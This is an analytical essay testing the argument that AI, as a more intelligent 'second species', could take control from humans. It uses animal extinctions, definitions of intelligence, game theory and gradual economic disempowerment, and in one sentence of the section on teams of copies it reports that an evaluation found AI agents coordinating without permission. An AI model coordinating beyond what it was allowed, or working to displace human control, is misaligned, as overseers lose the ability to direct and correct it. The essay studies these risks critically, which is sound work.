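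Russell gives intelligence more of the credit. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of intelligence. He coined the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and Russell writes, in a passage quoted in Matthew Butterick's *Domination*, that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

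Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw the strongest conclusion. Their 2025 book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky also credits human achievement to intelligence, observing that nearly everything around us except the air comes from our clever brains (cited in Stewart-Williams, *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*).

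Ngo's version in *AGI safety from first principles* adds the conditions that the machines are autonomous agents and have large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. Even then, Ngo claims only a "significant chance" that they would gain control of humanity's future, and only if people make no concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo also asks whether AI will outdo humans at the particular tasks by which humans maintain control, a narrower question than whether it will exceed them in general intelligence.

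The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most cautious version. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight" and questions whether intelligence best explains human control, even when it works through accumulated culture and technology. In a 2024 essay, he reduces the argument to two lines: advanced AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary". The 2024 version assumes that the machines are powerful, so it offers no reason to think that intelligence would make them so.

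A reconstruction that covers most of these versions has four premises:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Whatever made humans dominant would make a more intelligent group dominant over humans.
4. AI will become such a group.

If all four premises are true and the AI's goals conflict with human goals, humans would lose control of their future. The history of humans and other animals is relevant to the first three premises.

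### Whether humans dominate other species

AI Impacts states the first premise in terms of land, saying that when people and animals want the same place for different purposes, people tend to get their way. This is true of most large, slow-breeding animals, such as elephants in China, but much less true of small, fast-breeding ones, such as rats in New York.

Humans dominate other species more than they control them, as gorillas show. On the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa, guards and vets helped the number of mountain gorillas grow from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016. Further west, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Grauer's gorillas have lost more than half their number since the 1990s as war, mining and hunting spread through their forests, even though the law protected them throughout. The fate of both populations depends on humans, as Bostrom says, but people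 are deliberately shaping only the first. Russell's phrase "deign to allow" doesn't fit Grauer's gorillas, because it implies a decision and nobody decided that they should decline.

The argument's conclusion is about control, but the evidence from other species mostly shows that a stronger species displaces a weaker one, often without directing what happens. Displacement is still bad for the weaker species, and humans could also lose control of their future to something that gains no control itself. The Polish crown, for example, lost its last aurochs partly to a viral cattle disease, which could not direct anything.

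### Three meanings of intelligence

Whether intelligence explains human dominance depends on what the word means. The evidence is weakest for the narrowest meaning, an individual's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People had modern-sized brains for more than 230,000 years before extinctions accelerated, and Carlsmith accepts that a single human with no help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If this ability were the source of human power, any machine that solved problems better than people would already have what matters most.

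The writer David Chapman goes further in a passage reproduced in an online discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. This is an exaggeration, since Neanderthals killed 13-tonne elephants and lived through northern winters, which chimpanzees never did. Still, people could later do far more with brains of much the same size.

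Supporters can reply that better brains came first and made everything else possible, as in Bostrom's account. This makes intelligence necessary, which hardly anyone disputes, but good hands were necessary too. No animal could have made a bow without them, yet nobody expects an animal with better hands than ours to take over. To extend the pattern beyond humans, supporters need evidence that extra intelligence still adds power when knowledge, tools and population size stay the same.

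Some evidence comes from differences among people. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly related to income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel explains this by arguing that intelligence benefits others. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The comparison between countries is weak evidence of cause, however, because schooling, nutrition and health all raise test scores, and richer countries can afford more of them.

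If intelligence is defined more broadly, to include the ability to learn from others and add to what they know, the premise is much more likely to be true, since humans almost certainly needed some advantage over other apes in learning before culture could accumulate. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that learning from others in this way is central to human success, and that machines relying on processing power alone would therefore be unlikely to outcompete people intellectually. He adds that nothing prevents AI from having culture too.

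But if the capacity for culture set humans apart, it is less clear what would set something apart from humans, who already have it. In Henrich's model of skill, with 5,000 learners and the spread of their results, b, set to 1, a copying loss, a, of 14 lowers average skill by 4.91 points each generation. Halving the loss to 7 turns this into a gain of 2.09 points, so skill starts to accumulate, a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Halving it again to 3.5 raises the gain to 5.59 points, which makes accumulation 2.7 times as fast.

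A difference in speed could still matter a great deal. After ten generations, the faster group would be 35 points further ahead. But the slower group, unlike chimpanzees, could narrow the gap by copying some of the faster group's discoveries. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a better learner would get.

In the widest sense, intelligence is a whole society's ability to achieve its goals, with all its tools and institutions. Humans certainly dominate other animals because of that ability, but saying so explains very little. Patel points out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains makes it the same as power, and that Stalin would then have to count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer events. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming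 To Kill You* points out that markets do both. If "more intelligent" means "better able to get its way", a more intelligent group would prevail over humans by definition, and studying mammoths and moas adds nothing to the argument.

Carlsmith avoids this by using "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and by excluding "optimization power" and "achieving objectives." He adds that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, and that machines could form groups and use technology too.

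The argument fails if the meaning of "intelligence" changes between premises. A machine that outscores every student on an exam is more intelligent in the narrow sense, but it is not necessarily more capable than the society that ran the exam, and humans became dominant through that society's achievements.

### Elephants, moths and leopards

If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, it should do so among other animals. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths and do not seem to dominate them in any sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

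Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test of whether intelligence brings control than elephants and moths, which seldom want the same thing. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which are less intelligent but quite often kill them. Chimpanzees do dominate some species. Those at Ngogo, for example, nearly wiped out the local red colobus monkeys. But there is no sign of a general rule that the most intelligent species in a forest controls the others.

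Human dominance over thousands of species is closer to one piece of evidence that intelligence brings control than to thousands, because the same tools, numbers and organisation lie behind every case. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, shows how much this matters. Someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens, and then sees it happen s times in n trials, should put the chance of its happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting human dominance over 1,000 species as 1,000 successes gives a 99.9% chance that the next more intelligent group will dominate, while counting it as one success gives 67%. Adding the chimpanzees' success with colobus monkeys and their failures with leopards and mice to that one success lowers the chance to 50%.

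These numbers are not forecasts, because the formula treats every case as equally relevant. A gap between AI and humans could be more like the gap between humans and leopards than the one between chimpanzees and leopards. The usual reply to the objection is that humans passed some threshold above which intelligence counts for much more. But then the argument needs a second threshold above the human level, or at least some reason to think that the same advantages keep growing. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* leaves open whether a second threshold exists.

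The human threshold is also hard to identify. People in that discussion suggest accumulated knowledge, weapons better than any animal's, and shelter with stored food. Spears and cumulative culture both came hundreds of thousands of years before worldwide dominance, so neither was enough by itself. Steady growth in knowledge, population and geographic reach fits this history better than a single jump.

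### Why the cleverest people do not rule

The computer scientist Yann LeCun says the main fallacy in the debate about AI and human extinction is equating intelligence with dominance. He argues that even among humans, the most intelligent people are not the ones in charge. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of the staff do not want the leader's job. LeCun thinks the wish to dominate comes from a species' social life. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, while orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, do not.

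This is two objections, one about ability and one about motive. Patel supports the first, arguing that power depends mainly on having enough authority and trust to get many people to work together, and that extreme power may be even less related to abstract reasoning than to height.

People differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so a weak relation between intelligence and control among people is little evidence of what a much larger gap would do. Similarly, height matters in basketball even though a few extra centimetres are a poor guide to who is best among professional players, who are nearly all tall. A clever adviser also cannot simply overrule a president, because police, courts and other officials would side with the president, and these people have abilities similar to the adviser's and are far more numerous.

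However, the reply does not show that intelligence is enough. The president has an advantage over the adviser because other people cooperate with the president, and cooperation is one of the main things that separated humans from other animals. A newcomer that was more intelligent than any human but had nobody to carry out its plans would be in the adviser's position. How long it stayed there would depend on how many people it could persuade or pay to help, and how much it could do without them.

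The objection about motive is weaker. Hunters could have helped wipe out mammoths without wanting them gone, and the ants of Christmas Island killed millions of crabs without any ambition to dominate them. A group can dominate others without wanting to if pursuing its goals uses up what they live on. Butterick makes a similar point about AI, comparing its possible effect on people with a tornado's effect on houses, where there is "no intention of domination, yet domination nevertheless". He also asks why something would need to be intelligent to dominate humans. Smallpox did great harm without being intelligent, although people eventually eradicated it.

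LeCun is right that people would have little to fear from the intelligence of a machine with no goals that conflict with human ones. Ngo's version of the argument already includes such a conflict as a condition. LeCun expects people to design AI to be like the contented staff member. That is a prediction about engineering, and the behaviour of orangutans cannot confirm it.

### Species that share the same ground

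Most species neither destroy nor rule one another. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, and the monkeys tolerate them. The wolves catch rodents in about two-thirds of their attempts when geladas are around and in about a quarter when geladas are absent. People keep bees because bees pollinate crops, and swimmers mostly avoid jellyfish. A more intelligent group might similarly find humans useful, or not worth the effort of destroying or ruling.

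Evolutionary theory offers one reason animals often avoid serious fights. In the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, two animals want something worth V, such as a carcass. Each can fight for it or give way. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury. If both give way, they share it. The table shows the average result for the animal whose choice is on the left.

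| | Opponent fights | Opponent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Fights** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Gives way** | 0 | V/2 |

When injuries cost more than the prize is worth, neither choice is always best. If nearly everyone fights, it pays to give way, and if nearly everyone gives way, it pays to fight. The two do equally well when the share of fighters, p, satisfies

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which simplifies to p = V/C. With a prize worth 10 and an injury that costs 40, a quarter of the animals fight and the rest give way. Intelligence does not appear in the formula. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that the less intelligent side can even win. In the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, a driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel forces a rational opponent to swerve.

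But in the game, both sides risk the same injury. If one side nearly always wins and loses little by fighting, it gains from a fight whenever the prize is worth more than that small loss. The risk of injury gave hunters with long-range rifles no reason to spare bison. Restraint in nature mostly reflects a balance of power, so the weaker side cannot count on it when the balance is gone.

Counting peaceful pairs of species is misleading for a similar reason, since most pairs do not compete for anything important. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay, which AI Impacts also quotes, that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have. Where humans and large animals wanted the same land, the animals usually lost it.

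Being useful is better protection, but it lasts only until something else does the job more cheaply. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Their owners had nothing against the animals but bred fewer of them, which they could do because they controlled the animals' breeding.

Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more than any of these. Chimpanzees' ancestors did nothing to shape the lineage that became human, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. Bostrom likewise says that humans have the advantage of making the first move. That advantage is valuable mainly to people who can correct the move afterwards. People turned wolves into dogs over thousands of years by keeping the ones they could live with. The landowner who released rabbits in Australia also chose which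 animals to introduce, and when and where, but nobody has been able to undo the introduction.

### Whether intelligence helps a species to last

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, August 2026) questions whether general intelligence is such a great advantage. Klotz judges species by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets that could shelter in burrows or water, and researchers who study such events do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a 2016 study that found that mammals with larger brains have a higher risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

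Klotz's most original claim is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its owner's existence. *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that if this danger comes with intelligence itself, even an AI with the right goals would share it.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it sets a whole branch of the tree of life against a single species, humans. The oldest horseshoe crab fossils belong to different species from the ones alive today. Mammals, the branch that includes humans, have lasted more than 200 million years. Klotz acknowledges that the comparison is also biased, because we notice the simple lineages that survived and overlook the many that did not. The claim about self-made threats is too strong as well. Reindeer lack general intelligence,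 yet the herd on St Paul Island nearly wiped itself out by overgrazing. That was only one herd, though, and no animal other than humans seems able to endanger itself across the whole planet.

Lasting a long time is also different from being dominant. Horseshoe crabs have been around far longer than humans, yet drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of them a year and draw their blood to test vaccines for contamination. A species can also dominate others and then soon die out, so Klotz's evidence does not count against the third premise. It is better evidence that dominance does not give a species control over the consequences. On a smaller scale, the Polynesians who ate the last moas lost a source of food. Large brains are dangerous to a species because they go with slow breeding, which also made elephants and whales vulnerable.

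### A weaker argument that survives

The record supports the claim that a group with large advantages in everything that produced human power could displace another group, whether or not it meant to. Those advantages include the ability to learn, accumulated technique, numbers, coordination and the physical means to reach and use what others depend on. The record does not support the stronger claim that the more intelligent group always wins.

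Displacement also happens between groups of people, and it doesn't require a gap in intelligence when other gaps are wide enough. British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803, and within about 30 years violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, though their descendants still live there. The settlers were no more intelligent than the Aboriginal Tasmanians, but they had guns, ships, far more people to call on and a government that backed them. Some settlers also knew they were displacing others and intended to, unlike most of the hunters and farmers who displaced animals.

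The claim is about what could happen. Rabbits and rats have survived great disadvantages because they breed fast and are hard to find. Humans, by contrast, are large and easy to see, and their populations seldom grow by more than 3 or 4% a year, which is slower than those of the slow-breeding species in the overkill example. But there are more than eight billion humans, spread over every kind of land.

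Unlike the animals they displaced, humans can also work out what is happening and change their methods within years instead of generations. This ability is the best reason to doubt that humans will meet the same fate as other species, but it protects them only if they act together in time. The whaling countries did not, although they knew that whales were becoming scarce.

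## Whether AI systems have what made humans dominant

Most of the growth in human power over the past 100,000 years came from accumulated knowledge, coordination, tools and numbers. A machine that only reasoned better than people would have none of these. Today's AI systems have some version of all four, but most of their knowledge came from people, and they run on hardware that people build and power.

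### Knowledge taken from human writing

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) uses cases like that of Burke and Wills to argue that a machine without culture would probably not outcompete people. One example is a British expedition whose ships became trapped in ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. The crews were well equipped and their commander was on his fourth Arctic voyage, but they all died. A little over 50 years later, Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. A machine that had to work everything out for itself would be in much the same position as the British crews, however well it reasoned.

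Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out is a product of human cultural evolution. Levy foresaw that machines could pick up much of human culture from digitised books and newspapers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) guesses that AI will easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's store of knowledge.

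Some human knowledge isn't written down. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits, and that a factory contains know-how that even its owner could not write down. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing nardoo was also unwritten, so a model trained only on the explorers' journals would have learned the explorers' method, which made them ill.

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) makes a different objection to the second species argument. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one" difference, a step that can be taken only once. AI may improve human physics, for example, but it cannot repeat the step from having no physics to having some. People can also use computer science, economics and game theory to understand a good deal about a mind more capable than their own, whereas chimpanzees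 have no concepts for understanding human politics.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI's relation to people will resemble people's relation to chimpanzees, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay dominant. The British settlers and the Aboriginal Tasmanians both had language and cumulative technology, and their remaining differences were still enough for the settlers to displace the Tasmanians.

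Vinding's chess figures also support this point. Ratings run from about 300 for an early beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3,600. Vinding instead uses these figures to conclude that the range of human ability is wide and the room above it fairly small. But a player 700 points behind can expect to score less than two points in a hundred games, so a fairly small lead in ability can be enough to win a direct contest almost every time. Chess gives both sides the same pieces, however, and outside a game the weaker player may have far more allies and resources.

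### What AI has added to mathematics

Levy argued that in a changing world, machines would have to help develop culture as well as copy it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result. In 2024 they wrote that systems of many AI agents still failed at "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates opportunities for the next.

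By 2026 AI was adding to human knowledge, most clearly in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was, roughly, that if such a formula is reversible near every point, it is reversible overall. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. It is a formula in three variables that sends three different points to the same place, so the result does not determine the starting point.

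Anyone with the right training can check the counterexample with a brief calculation. Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it, because 1,329 coefficients must all cancel, far more than the number that can be adjusted. Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote that explanation to rely on fewer apparent miracles. People therefore improved on a machine's discovery, as they do with one another's.

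People have a harder time building on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, because the proof is about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs, as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

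TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans. At 1,000 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need eight and a half years to read it. Mathematicians can rely on the result, but they cannot learn much from the method until someone extracts it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how experts have already done this for an AI proof of a weaker statement. Levy hoped that people would keep up with machines by adopting their innovations. That will be difficult if machines produce new knowledge faster than people can put it into a form they understand.

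Mathematics may also make AI look more powerful than it is in other fields. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, so we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to design better weapons by itself. Hard mathematical problems can be an exception, because if no individual can solve one, humanity as a whole cannot either. The first machine to solve such a problem overtakes both the best mathematician and the rest of society.

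Proofs are also unusually easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks of this kind and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A proof checker can reject thousands of failed attempts without harm, but a hospital has to try a new way of working on patients and wait to learn whether it is better. AI clearly adds to human knowledge now, but the best evidence comes from a field where answers can be checked quickly.

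### Teams of copies

AI models also work in large teams, with many agents sharing a project. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stress that what such teams achieve needs to be independently evaluated. Agents sometimes organise themselves, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an evaluation had coordinated without permission.

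Copies of one AI model can pass on a skill without loss, which no human group has ever been able to do. In Henrich's model of skill, when ten people learn the easier skill with a copying loss (a) of 7 and a spread of results (b) of 1, their average skill falls by 4.12 points each generation. People need hundreds of learners to maintain the skill, but a handful of AI copies could improve it. With no copying loss (a = 0), the average skill of ten copies would rise by 0.72 points each generation, even if their results varied only a quarter as much (b = 0.25).

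The calculation assumes that the copies can tell which result is best, which is much easier with a proof than with a business plan. It also assumes that one copy's discovery reaches the others, which requires shared notes or code, or further training. If all the copies produced the same result, b would be zero and they would not improve. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so adding more of them may help less than adding people who think differently.

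Levy makes the hopeful argument that because groups reason better when their members disagree, AI systems would have reason to want people to flourish and contribute other points of view. This would protect people only weakly. Levy concedes that machines might simulate the diversity they need, and even if they could not, they would need only some people, who would not have to be in charge of anything.

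### Numbers and tools that people supply

Training a human expert takes years, but anyone with the files and enough hardware can start another copy of a trained AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that the copy requires only the computing resources it uses. In terms of the overkill equation, AI has a very high maximum growth rate, r. But its carrying capacity, K, depends on the supply of chips and electricity, and people run the factories and power stations that provide them.

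City rats depend on people too, but they find food in millions of places that nobody can secure at once. The most capable AI models run in a limited number of data centres with known owners. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to end foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both for every customer within hours.

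However, Anthropic cooperated with the order, and nothing suggests the models resisted. The order also worked because one company controlled access. No government could do the same to a model whose files are public, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

AI systems can write their own software, but they still need people to make chips and repair power lines. They also depend on people for a place in society. Grace observes that people's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or give them legal rights, and that people may not do the same for AI. An AI system whose earnings go to its owner can do valuable work for years without gaining power.

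Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments. A system can have influence without legal rights if managers and officials routinely follow its advice. The ability to switch it off also becomes less useful as people rely on it more. A company that has replaced its accountants and planners with AI can still disconnect the system, but may be unable to operate the next day.

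### Foresight and speed

The greatest human advantage, which Carlsmith stresses, is that people design AI systems. They choose the training data, test the results and decide what to release. People can also recognise a danger before it arrives and pass laws against it. AI systems have the advantage in speed, since they can work without rest and developers can update them much faster than people can learn new skills.

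Shared training could help either side. When developers find a fault in one copy, they know every other copy has it, and they can correct them all. A fault they miss is also in every copy and could cause the same failure in thousands of places at once. Human workers vary more, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

How much AI's speed matters depends on how quickly the rest of society can change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will have more time to respond than the rate of technical progress suggests.

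But the legislatures and regulators that would have to respond to AI are themselves slow to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that institutions need serious reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Competition may also shorten the delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that hand decisions to AI. If so, faster organisations may replace slow ones before the slow ones adapt.

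These views are partly compatible, because one is mainly about the pace of change and the other about its direction. Tractors and cars replaced America's workhorses, though it took decades. A similar delay would help people only if they used it to prepare, which horses could not do.

### Losing influence without a conflict

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

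AI could remove the second reason and then weaken the first. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, employers stop hiring people. People then have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less need for productive citizens. Companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby against rules that would slow this process.

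The best historical evidence for this comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can become less dependent on their citizens and less responsive to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, although Norway still needed people to staff its schools, offices and army.

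Companies pursuing profit could hand control to AI systems without intending the wider result, much as hunters pursuing food caused extinctions they did not intend. A band that spared the mammoths in its valley left them for the next band, and a company that keeps people in charge may similarly lose customers to one that puts AI in charge. In both cases the harm builds up from many separate decisions, and no single person or group can prevent it by behaving well.

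But people killed mammoths because mammoths were useful as food, whereas in this scenario people lose influence because they are no longer useful. The workhorses that tractors replaced are a better comparison than the one Kulveit and colleagues make, to cattle on an industrial farm. Those cattle depend on systems that they neither understand nor influence, but farmers keep them in enormous numbers because they are profitable.

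Comparisons with animals leave out that people would be on both sides. Mammoths had no say in what hunters did, but people own the AI companies, work for them, buy from them and elect the governments that regulate them. People would lose their influence only if many of them kept making or accepting decisions that gave it away, and some would profit from doing so. Much of the struggle could therefore be between people who gain from replacing human workers and people who lose.

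People could also lose influence without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. It is much harder to show that absolute disempowerment would happen, because AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for these resources and governments would have to let them. In the overkill model, by contrast, every kill directly reduces the population.

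Unlike the mammoth hunters, people today have been told of the danger in advance and have some ways to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI's ownership of assets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. A country that adopts the rules alone may also fall behind others.
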